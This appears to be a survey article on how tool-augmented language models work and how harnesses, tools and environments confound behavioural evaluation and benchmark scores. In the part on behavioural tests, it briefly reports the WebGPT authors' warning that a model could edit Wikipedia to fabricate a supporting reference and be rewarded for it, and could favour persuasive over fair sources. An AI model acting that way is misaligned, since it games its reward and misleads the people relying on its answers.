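# Tool-augmented language models and how tool use changes behavioural evaluation

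## How language models use tools

A tool-augmented language model is connected to software that can fetch documents, run calculations, change records or supply images. The results are added to the text from which the model continues. Coding assistants, research assistants and automated customer-service desks work this way. A customer-service model, for example, can look up a shop's rules before it writes about a refund or issues one. The ability to look things up and take actions changes what a test of the model's behaviour has to record.

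### From text to tool calls

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's context, which is the text supplied to it so far, and its parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training. A plain model works only this way, with no tools, retrieval or sensory input. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) listed weaknesses of plain models at the time, including exact arithmetic, recent events and the current date. Larger models have since become far better at arithmetic, but their parameters still can't contain information that didn't exist when they were trained, such as this morning's stock level.

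Tools get round this without changing the model's basic operation. Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in their survey of the early work, *Augmented Language Models*, define a tool as an external module that a rule or a special token typically triggers and whose output enters the model's context. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and its arguments. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, writes in its guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". Software outside the model recognises the format of the call and runs the matching code.

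The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software that runs the model's tool calls. It consists of the prompts, the tool descriptions, any memory, the parser that reads tool calls and the rules for stopping. The environment is whatever the tools act on in a test, such as a database, a website, a file system or a simulated user.

The harness first has to supply a description of each tool. The developer writes the tool's name, a note on what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax on which the company has trained the model. Like any other input, the descriptions take up context, the developer pays for them by the token, and their wording can affect the output.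 The tool's code is not in the context, so a delete command that a tester has disconnected looks the same to the model as a working one.

Given the tool descriptions and a user's message, the model emits plain text, a tool call, or several calls at once. In *Agent Evaluation*, Wolfe describes how the Qwen3 models mark the start and end of each call with special tokens. When the end marker appears, the harness halts generation, parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and resumes generation. Commercial services hide the markers and provide a label called a stop reason instead. In Anthropic's version, whenever the stop reason is "tool_use", the harness runs the tools and sends the whole conversation back with the results attached. The loop ends when the model finishes its turn, reaches a token limit, produces a preset stop sequence or refuses. Harness developers often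 limit the number of steps as well.

The harness can also control whether the model calls a tool. By default, OpenAI lets the model decide, but one setting forbids calls, another requires at least one, and a third forces a particular tool. A run under the third setting is not evidence that the model would have chosen that tool on its own.

### A refund, step by step

An imaginary shop has an assistant with three tools. `get_order` reads an order from the database, `search_policy` searches the shop's rules, and `issue_refund` writes to the database and sends money. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

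The harness sends the model its instructions, today's date (3 November), the three tool descriptions and the customer's message. The model emits a call to `get_order` with the argument `order_id: 48213`. The call also carries an identifier that lets the harness match the result to the call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. The harness queries the database and finds one kettle, priced at £34.00 and delivered on 28 October.

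The harness adds that record to the context and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a call to `search_policy` with the query "refund for item damaged on arrival". The search returns two passages. Under the policy, the shop refunds damaged goods in full if the customer reports the damage within 30 days of delivery, and a member of staff must approve any refund above £50.

On the third pass, the model has the order and the rules in context and emits a call to `issue_refund` for order 48213 and £34.00. The harness checks that the arguments fit the schema, adds a row to the refunds table, changes the order's status and returns a confirmation number. On the fourth pass, the model emits only a short message telling the customer that £34.00 is on its way to her card. The loop stops because this output contains no tool call.

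The trace is the full record of this run: the messages, the three calls, the three results and the final answer. The end state is how the run left the environment, here with one new refund and one changed order. If the model had skipped the third call and gone straight to its closing message, the customer would have read the same sentence but received nothing. The difference would be visible only in the trace or the database.

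The shop's developers also influence which errors are possible. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in an argument that the application already has. If the customer opened the chat from her order page, the harness can attach the order number in code, and then the model cannot refund the wrong order. If a tester finds no wrong-order refunds in that shop, the result reflects the code rather than the model. This is one reason to attribute scores to the model and harness together.

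### Retrieval, computation, action and sensory input

An external connection can add retrieval, action, computation and sensory input, and the kettle case used the first two. `get_order` and `search_policy` retrieve text that the model did not have, without changing the source. `issue_refund` performs an action that changes the world. For computation, a calculator or code interpreter works out a result that the model would otherwise have to predict token by token. Sensory input could be a photograph of the cracked kettle, a screenshot or a reading from a robot's camera. It may arrive with the user's message or as the result of a call, since OpenAI allows a tool to return an image.

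The boundary between tools that act and other tools is not firm. Mialon and colleagues reserve the verb "act" for calls that affect the virtual or physical world, but they also point out that a model outputs Python code to solve a sum in the same way that it outputs Python code to move a robotic arm. A code interpreter that a developer installed for arithmetic may be able to delete files. Even a web search sends a query to someone else's server. Whether a call counts as an action therefore depends on what the environment permits, so a tester has to check the environment rather than rely on the tool's name.

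### How developers built the ability

Retrieval came first. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same length. The retriever picks the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's, five or ten of them during training. The system joins each passage to the question and hands the pair to a generator, a language model of 400 million parameters called BART. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

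$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage, and the second is the generator's probability for the answer given that passage. Training adjusts the question encoder and the generator together, without requiring anyone to label the right passage.

On Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, this system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a much larger model without retrieval. Replacing the index updated the system's knowledge without retraining. When none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer, the system still got 11.8% of questions right, so the generator was also drawing on knowledge stored in its parameters. Testers therefore can't assume that an answer came from the retrieved documents just because they were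 in the context.

People now use "RAG" for any system that answers with documents fetched from a collection and placed in the context. In the original design, the system retrieves documents for every question, whether or not the question needs them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) let the model control retrieval. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a specific task) to operate a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and some other details, and had to reply with one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find text, scroll, quote a passage, go back or finish. Any other output counted as an invalid action and used up a step. Browsing ended when the model issued the finish command, reached the maximum number of actions, or reached the maximum total length of quotations.

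The training data were about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged two answers to one question. The best system imitated the demonstrations, then generated 64 answers per question and kept the one ranked highest by a reward model, a second network trained on the comparisons. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which later became central to tool use, helped less here than sampling more answers.

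Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did most of their work in *ReAct* without any training. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few worked examples, each of which alternated thoughts, actions and observations. The actions were searching Wikipedia, looking something up within a page and finishing with an answer. A thought is free text that has no effect outside the model and changes only the context for later steps. They treat thoughts as actions too, enlarging the set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language.

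The scores were mixed. The table gives exact-match scores on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Reasoning and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Reasoning alone and ReAct had nearly equal accuracy on HotpotQA but failed for different reasons, which accuracy scores alone would not show. The authors labelled a sample of runs by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures under reasoning alone and none under ReAct. Under ReAct, 47% of failures came from faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same steps, and 23% came from uninformative searches.

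*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains. It attributes performance in sequential tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, disrupted the results. This criticism does not invalidate the loop itself, and today's models seldom depend on such examples. But it does undermine the habit of treating a sensible thought followed by a sensible action in a trace as proof that the thought produced the action.

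Toolformer asked whether a model could learn when to call a tool with hardly any human labelling. Schick and colleagues had GPT-J, a model of 6.7 billion parameters, insert candidate calls into ordinary web text after seeing a few examples. There were five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. They ran every candidate call and kept it only if

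$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on the tokens after position $i$, which is low when the model gives the actual next words a high probability. $L_i^+$ is the loss when the model has both the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result, so a call doesn't count as helpful if its wording alone gives the answer away. The threshold $\tau_f$ sets how large the improvement must be, and the weighting counts only the next five tokens. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator call that returns 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, so the call stays. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples kept from 994 to 138.

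The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the annotated text. On three sets of factual statements with a missing word, the fine-tuned model scored 5.2 to 18.6 points higher than the best version of GPT-J without tools. They also tested the fine-tuned model with tool calls blocked, an early example of comparing the same model with and without its tools. The filtering rule suits lookups and sums, but it could not have taught a model when to issue a refund, because the value of a refund does not depend on whether it helps the model predict the next five words.

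According to Kommunicate, OpenAI launched function calling in June 2023, which let application developers describe any tool in a schema and get structured calls back. Models now learned to call tools in training, which made them work better with some tools than others. Anthropic publishes standard schemas for a few common tools, such as a command line and a text editor. It reports that Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because the company trained the model on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas.

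Reinforcement learning came next. The model attempts a task with tools, a check scores the outcome, and training makes the outputs that led to good scores more likely. *ASTRA* (2026) follows the common order of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic multi-step tool use, to give the model a competent start, and then reinforcement learning in environments where rules can verify the result. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools within their chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes an answer, according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*. The pattern resembles ReAct's, but the models learn it through training instead of from examples in the prompt.

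Connecting tools still took a lot of work because every data source needed its own integration. In November 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a common standard. A program called a server provides tools, and any application that supports the protocol can use them. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, noted that servers can also provide documents and ready-made prompts, so connecting to one may add more than a list of functions to the context. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers by July 2026.

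The version of the protocol released that month dropped sessions, so each request now stands alone. A tool that needs to keep track of something between calls returns an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The maintainers say on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that this works better than state hidden in the connection. The handle also appears in the trace, which helps anyone reading it.

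### The leading systems of late 2026

Current systems still run the loop from the refund example, but at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, which accepts images as well as text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A subagent is another model run with its own context, and the main run assigns it part of the job.

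In the plain loop, every tool result enters the model's context. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a newer alternative in which the model writes a script that calls the tools, and only the script's final output reaches the model. For example, one script can make 20 lookups, one per employee, and return only the names of those who overspent. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the method cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service with one or two calls per turn, it left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more. OpenAI supports the same technique in GPT-6 Astra.

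The trace a tester reads can therefore include material that is missing from the model's context. The harness can log all 20 lookups even though the model received only the summary. If the model breaks a rule that appeared in one of the raw results, the tester has to check whether the rule reached the model before concluding that the model disregarded it. The trace and the context differ more in long runs because harnesses use compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary or, as Wolfe describes, removes old tool results to save space.

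Some products also check a tool call before executing it, so a model can attempt an action that is never carried out. OpenAI, for example, offers policies that can require a person's approval before consequential actions, and automated review of tool calls that might be unsafe or unauthorised.

### What a behavioural test has to deal with

Behavioural evaluation measures what a system does under specified conditions, using its answers, its tool calls and the end states it leaves behind. It differs from inspecting a model's internal workings and from measuring the best the model can do, though a single run can also provide evidence of capability. Psychology-style evaluation is a branch of behavioural evaluation that borrows instruments designed for people, such as questionnaires and controlled experiments on judgement. Questionnaires collect self-reports, which are the model's answers about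 its own traits, attitudes or intentions. In a controlled experiment, a tester might show an irrelevant number to one group of runs and see whether their estimates drift towards it, an effect called anchoring. Both instruments are used to measure a construct, meaning a trait or ability, such as risk-taking, that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists designed them for subjects who sit and answer questions, and a tool-augmented model departs from that setting in several ways.

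A tool-using model's outputs can be actions with effects. When a questionnaire asks about refunding a customer outside the rules, the model only writes an answer, but with `issue_refund` connected it can make the payment. Nakano and colleagues warned early on that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model happened to try it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because its browser could only send search queries and follow existing links. A tester therefore has to decide which effects to permit before the first run, and restore the environment to its original condition before each later run.

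The system also selects part of its own input. When testing a model without tools, the experimenter writes all the context before the answer. A model that can search adds the results of its own queries, so two runs of the same test item may use different evidence. On the live web, the pages also change between runs. This makes it harder to trace a wrong answer to one cause. Uninformative searches were behind 23% of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, and these errors lay partly in the query, partly in a deliberately crude search tool, and partly in what the model did with a poor result. Bias in an answer may also begin with the search. The WebGPT paper reports that the model tended to accept the assumptions built into a question, and warns that its training gave it an incentive to pick references that judges would find convincing even where these did not reflect the evidence fairly.

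Models using tools often act over many steps, so small error rates compound. If each step of a 50-step task went right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run would succeed only 36% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because models often notice and fix their mistakes and can also get stuck in loops. The actual success rate may therefore be higher or lower than 36%, and evaluators can measure it only by repeating full runs. The harness also affects how long a run lasts. Yao and colleagues stopped ReAct after seven steps on HotpotQA, while Nakano and colleagues allowed WebGPT up to 100 browsing actions. An evaluation with a seven-step limit cannot distinguish a model that would have corrected itself at step eight from one that does not correct itself.

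## Deciding what is under test

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 95 of 100 test refunds correctly. The tester could report this as a finding about the model, the model in that harness, or the shop's whole deployed system. A finding about the model should still hold in another harness. A finding about the model in one harness covers only that harness's prompts, tools and step limit. A finding about the deployed system also covers whatever else affects the customer, including the live database, the permission checks and the employee who approves refunds above £50.

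Evidence for one of these claims can be useless for another. If staff turn down every improper refund, the service is safe in that respect, but the end state doesn't show whether the model keeps trying to issue them. The tester therefore has to decide which claim to test before building the test.

### Why a score does not isolate the model

When two models get different scores on a tool-use benchmark, the models may differ, but so may the prompts, the tools or the environment. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem. A simple formula shows what they mean. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of models and harnesses on medical tasks, splits the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ into parts:

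$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over everything, $\alpha_m$ is the model's effect, $\beta_h$ is the harness's effect, and $\varepsilon$ is variation between repeated runs. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is whatever is peculiar to that pairing. If one laboratory tests model A in harness 1 and another tests model B in harness 2, the gap between their scores (leaving out run-to-run variation) is

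$$(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\beta_1 - \beta_2) + (\gamma_{A1} - \gamma_{B2})$$

Readers usually want the first bracket. The published scores give them only the sum.

Many of the causes are mundane. A model may emit a tool call with a stray comma, which a strict parser rejects and a lenient one repairs. One provider's content filter may block a prompt that another lets through, making the model look incompetent. When a long run overflows the context, one harness discards the oldest material while another searches it for the relevant parts. Prompts differ too, and Zhu and colleagues compare two of them. The prompt in BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, is about 200 words long. The one in smolagents, a general-purpose harness, is about 2,000 words long and adds worked examples and a planning procedure.

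The proposal is for evaluators to keep the setup around the task constant, without removing every difference between tests. A customer-service test, for example, still needs a shop policy and refund tools, which are part of the task.

### What fixed configurations revealed

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The evaluation took 21,730 rollouts (single attempts at a task) and cost about $40,000. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

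HAL used the same software to launch and log all runs. On most benchmarks, every model used one harness built for that benchmark, and on three the team also tried a general-purpose harness. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the task is to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix bugs in real software. On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, the better harness depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which testing with only one harness would not have shown.

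In HAL's results on Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, for accuracies two points apart. This is weaker evidence because both the model and the harness changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the ninefold cost gap. Later checks also found grading and cost errors in HAL, which makes its broad patterns safer to use than its exact figures.

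The logs showed how a harness can contradict a benchmark's instructions. AssistantBench tells the system to return a blank if it cannot find the answer, but the harness told it to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Models sometimes put their explanation for abstaining in the answer box, and the scorer marked these responses wrong.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, went further and put seven benchmarks into one shared harness. (Pengyu Zhu is also the first author of the paper on the identification problem.) They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaced its prompts, tool-call format and error handling. They ran 15 models over 24 domains in more than 400,000 rollouts. Some scores rose sharply and others collapsed.

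| Test | Model | Original harness (%) | Shared harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, interactions judged safe | Qwen2.5-72B | 37.3 | 22.9 |

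On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o went from 41 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo to 27 points behind. But the original scores are the ones published with the benchmarks, so several things changed at once, possibly including the model version. The table shows that published rankings may not hold when the set-up changes, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

From reading the traces, Zhu and colleagues suggest an explanation for the safety result. The shared tool-call format may have let more actions through, including unsafe ones that parsing failures had previously stopped. If they are right, the harness's parsing failures had made the model look safer than it was.

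They also compared live web access with saved pages while keeping the harness the same. GPT-4o-mini's score on a research task rose from 30.6% with live access to 68.3% with saved pages. Some live pages had vanished or blocked automated visitors, but the gain doesn't measure the web's unreliability alone. The team built the saved collection from the benchmark's official reference pages, so the model also had a smaller and cleaner set of documents to search.

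### How large the harness effect is

Estimates of how much the harness matters vary widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. In six of nine comparisons, the order of two models reversed between two harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

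Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared changing the harness with rerunning the same configuration, a control that this literature had mostly lacked. They tested seven models in three harnesses that people use for real work: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same one. On a larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% in all three harnesses. Some pairings of model and harness were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit the output limit, but it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

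*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether systems can organise scattered information, found average harness effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, compared with a spread of 27.2 points between models. By contrast, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a gap of 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 between the best and worst of three harnesses on general-assistant questions. That gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different set of tools from the other two, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the control loop.

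These results can be reconciled because the studies compared different kinds of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and compared a deliberately bare harness with an elaborate one, which makes the harness effect large relative to the model effect. Liu and Han compared finished products, whose developers had presumably already fixed the worst faults. The nine models in *InfoOrgBench* differed greatly in ability. The ratio of harness effect to model effect depends on which models and harnesses a study includes, so no single ratio applies generally. A tester can't assume that the harness effect is negligible for a new pairing of model and harness, but a difference of a few points in a single run is poor evidence that it is large.

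### Two models in two harnesses

Zhang and colleagues recommend, as the smallest design that can separate the effects, two models in two harnesses on the same tasks. Imagine these percentages:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| Average | 63 | 66 | 64.5 |

B leads by 6 points in harness 1, and A leads by 8 in harness 2. A's average is 1 point higher, so a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the models are about equal, which is false in both harnesses.

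In the formula, the model effects are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the harness effects are −1.5 for harness 1 and +1.5 for harness 2. Without an interaction, A in harness 1 would score $64.5 + 0.5 - 1.5 = 63.5$. Its actual score is 60, so the interaction is −3.5. The interaction is also −3.5 for B in harness 2, and it is +3.5 for A in harness 2 and B in harness 1. Squaring the effects and adding them over the four cells gives 1 for the model, 9 for the harness and 49 for the interaction, so the interaction accounts for 83% of the variation.

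Different laboratories could publish any of four accurate comparisons from this table, with A trailing by 6 or 2, or leading by 4 or 8.

The tester should check whether the interaction could be noise. A gained 10 points from the switch to harness 2 and B lost 4, a difference of 14. With 100 tasks per cell and independent outcomes, the standard error of that difference is about 9.5 points, so chance could easily produce it. With about 180 tasks per cell, a 14-point difference would just reach the usual threshold for significance. Using the same tasks in every cell generally helps, because each task's difficulty then affects all four scores.

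More tasks would confirm that the ranking flips between these two harnesses. They would not tell us which model would win in a third. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked this out for HAL's data. They estimate how well a ranking reflects lasting differences on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V}{V + N}, \qquad N = \frac{V_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{V_{\text{harness}}}{H} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{T H}$$

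Here $V$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, and $N$ is the variance that can disturb the ranking. Within $N$, $V_{\text{task}}$ is the variance that arises because models suit particular tasks, $V_{\text{harness}}$ is the variance that arises because they suit particular harnesses, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. $T$ and $H$ are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Only adding harnesses reduces $V_{\text{harness}}/H$, however many tasks are used.

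Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. On Online Mind2Web, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses. Still, they suggest that money for another thousand rollouts should often go towards a second or third harness.

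### A common harness or the best one for each model

Zhu and colleagues compare a common harness to a wind tunnel. Engineers test two wings at the same air speed and density to compare the wings themselves, so it doesn't matter that the conditions differ from real flight. Zhu and colleagues advise against using a product such as Claude Code as the common harness, because its developer tuned it to the company's own model. A rival's model would then lose points for working badly with a harness designed for a different model.

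No harness is neutral. Anthropic trains Claude on particular schemas for a command line and a text editor, so a shared harness with different tools would put Claude at a disadvantage that many of its users never encounter. Zhang and colleagues accept a locked harness as a valid design, but say the resulting ranking holds only in that harness.

The alternative is to give each model the harness in which it does best. This is closer to what a careful buyer would get, and it suits claims about what a model could do. Starace points out that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds for this reason. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. Unequal tuning can produce differences between models, just as unequal harnesses can. The tester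 should also choose each model's harness using tasks separate from the final test, because picking the highest of several scores rewards lucky runs.

Behavioural tests often lack a clear standard for the "best" harness. The harness that completes the most refunds may also let through the most forbidden calls, meaning tool calls that the test's rules define in advance as violations. A shop that wants to know what its customers will experience should test its own harness. For a claim about the model's tendencies, it is more useful to report the rate of forbidden calls separately for each of several harnesses than to average the rates.

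### Competence, performance and borrowed ability

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having lost the language. Likewise, a model may be able to do a task even if the parser rejects its tool calls. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability, which is why evaluators call such scores lower bounds on ability. A high score can also mislead. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which a system had come across the benchmark's answers online.

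Tools complicate the distinction because they can supply an ability as well as reveal one. Philosophers had a version of this argument long before language models. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) ask where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins, and defend active externalism, the view that the environment can play an active part in driving thought. As Gertler summarises it, a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her cognitive processing. Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook what other people would remember. They hold that some of his beliefs are in the notebook.

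In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa quote Clark's conditions for counting an aid as part of a person's mind. These include that the person can get at the information easily when needed and trusts it about as much as a clear memory. Adams and Aizawa reject the conclusion that an aid meeting these conditions is part of the mind. They think it rests on a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that an object is part of a thinker because it interacts with the thinker. For example, a pencil can help a mathematician with a sum without doing any thinking itself.

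Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*. He agrees that mere connection isn't enough, and argues that the connection must make information available for the right kind of use within a problem-solving routine. A pencil doesn't have to think on its own to be part of a cognitive system, any more than a single neuron does. Critics regard this as a retreat, since the argument now depends mostly on what counts as "the right kind of use".

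An evaluator can leave the dispute open and choose the test according to the claim being made. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 long multiplications right by itself and 98 with a calculator. The score of 70 is the relevant one if the claim is that the model can multiply, because with the calculator the model would not be doing the multiplication. If the claim is that an accounting assistant gives its users correct totals, the evaluator should use the 98, since nobody uses the assistant without its calculator. Neither score is enough to show that the model knows when and how to use a calculator. For that, the evaluator has to read the traces to see when the model called the calculator, whether it entered the right numbers, and whether it copied the result correctly.

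Clark would be more willing than Adams and Aizawa to credit the whole system with the arithmetic, but both sides would expect the same 98. The conditions on trust and access still help to set the boundary of a test. A memory file that the assistant always has and routinely relies on belongs in the system under test if the claim is about the assistant in ordinary use. A live web search is harder to place because its contents change and the system should not trust all of them. The tester may count the search tool as part of the system and the pages as part of the environment.

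### What a report has to disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and after an afternoon of reading they couldn't tell which to cite. They then took twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks and scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the inference settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures.

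The eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and the four static ones, which involve no tools, averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or fixed its software environment with a digest, a fingerprint computed from the files. Several relied on a version label that someone can later attach to different files. The gap comes from fields other than the harness field, above all cost and identity. The paper attributes part of it to the harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, but by its own scores the agent average without that field is still about 0.36.

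This was a pilot. One auditor scored everything in a single pass, and for two papers read only the abstract and the code repository's introductory page. The sample contains only papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them years old, so it is weak evidence of how companies now report results. But the fields are sensible, and Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "Harness Card" that adds permissions and human approval. These fields, together with the problems above, suggest the following minimum for a behavioural test.

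| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns the model, the model in a named harness, or a deployed system |
| Model | Exact version, provider, date of the runs, sampling and reasoning settings |
| Harness | Version, full prompts and tool descriptions, memory, parsing and retry rules, stopping rules |
| Controls on actions | Permissions, human approvals, and whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation |
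| Environment | Digest of the software, starting data, and whether web pages were live or saved |
| Tasks and scoring | Benchmark version, which tasks and how many, version of the scorer |
| Repetition | Runs per task, how the tester combined them, and the spread between reruns |
| Cost and failures | Tokens, tool calls, money, and failures counted by cause |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the system prompt in place of the prompt itself. A hash is a short code that changes if the prompt does, so readers can use it to confirm that two tests used the same wording. But they can't use it to see whether the prompt told the model to refund first and check later, so a behavioural report should include the prompt's text. If a company keeps its prompt secret, an outside tester can still make a claim about that product on that date, but not about the model inside it.

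## Choosing a benchmark of tool use

Writing good tasks to test a claim is slow, so many testers start from a benchmark, a published set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks of tool use differ in their tasks, their tools and what counts as success. For example, a benchmark that checks only the form of a call would give full marks to a model that writes correctly formed refund calls but refunds people who aren't entitled to a refund.

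### Writing one correct call

A tool-using model must first turn a request into a valid call. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks this skill down into understanding the tool descriptions, judging whether the request needs a tool, choosing the right one and filling in its arguments. The best-known test of this skill is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*.

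In a basic BFCL task, the model receives a request and descriptions of one or more functions. With the shop's tools, the request might be "Where is order 48213?", and the correct output would call `get_order` with that number. The scorer parses the call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from each argument and value, and compares these parts with a reference answer without running the function. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method accepts arguments in a different order but is strict about types, so an order number in quotation marks fails if the schema requires an integer. Some tasks need several calls at once, and others offer several functions of which only one fits. In irrelevance tasks, no function fits, and the model passes by making no call.

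The check takes little compute, gives the same result every time and works for thousands of functions. It is least reliable when an argument is free text. "Refund for item damaged on arrival" and "damaged goods refund" might find the same page of the shop's rules, but they are different strings. *MAVEN* (2026) objects more broadly that syntax-tree matching may not capture whether a call is right in meaning. Because the functions aren't run, the check also can't show what the model would do with the result.

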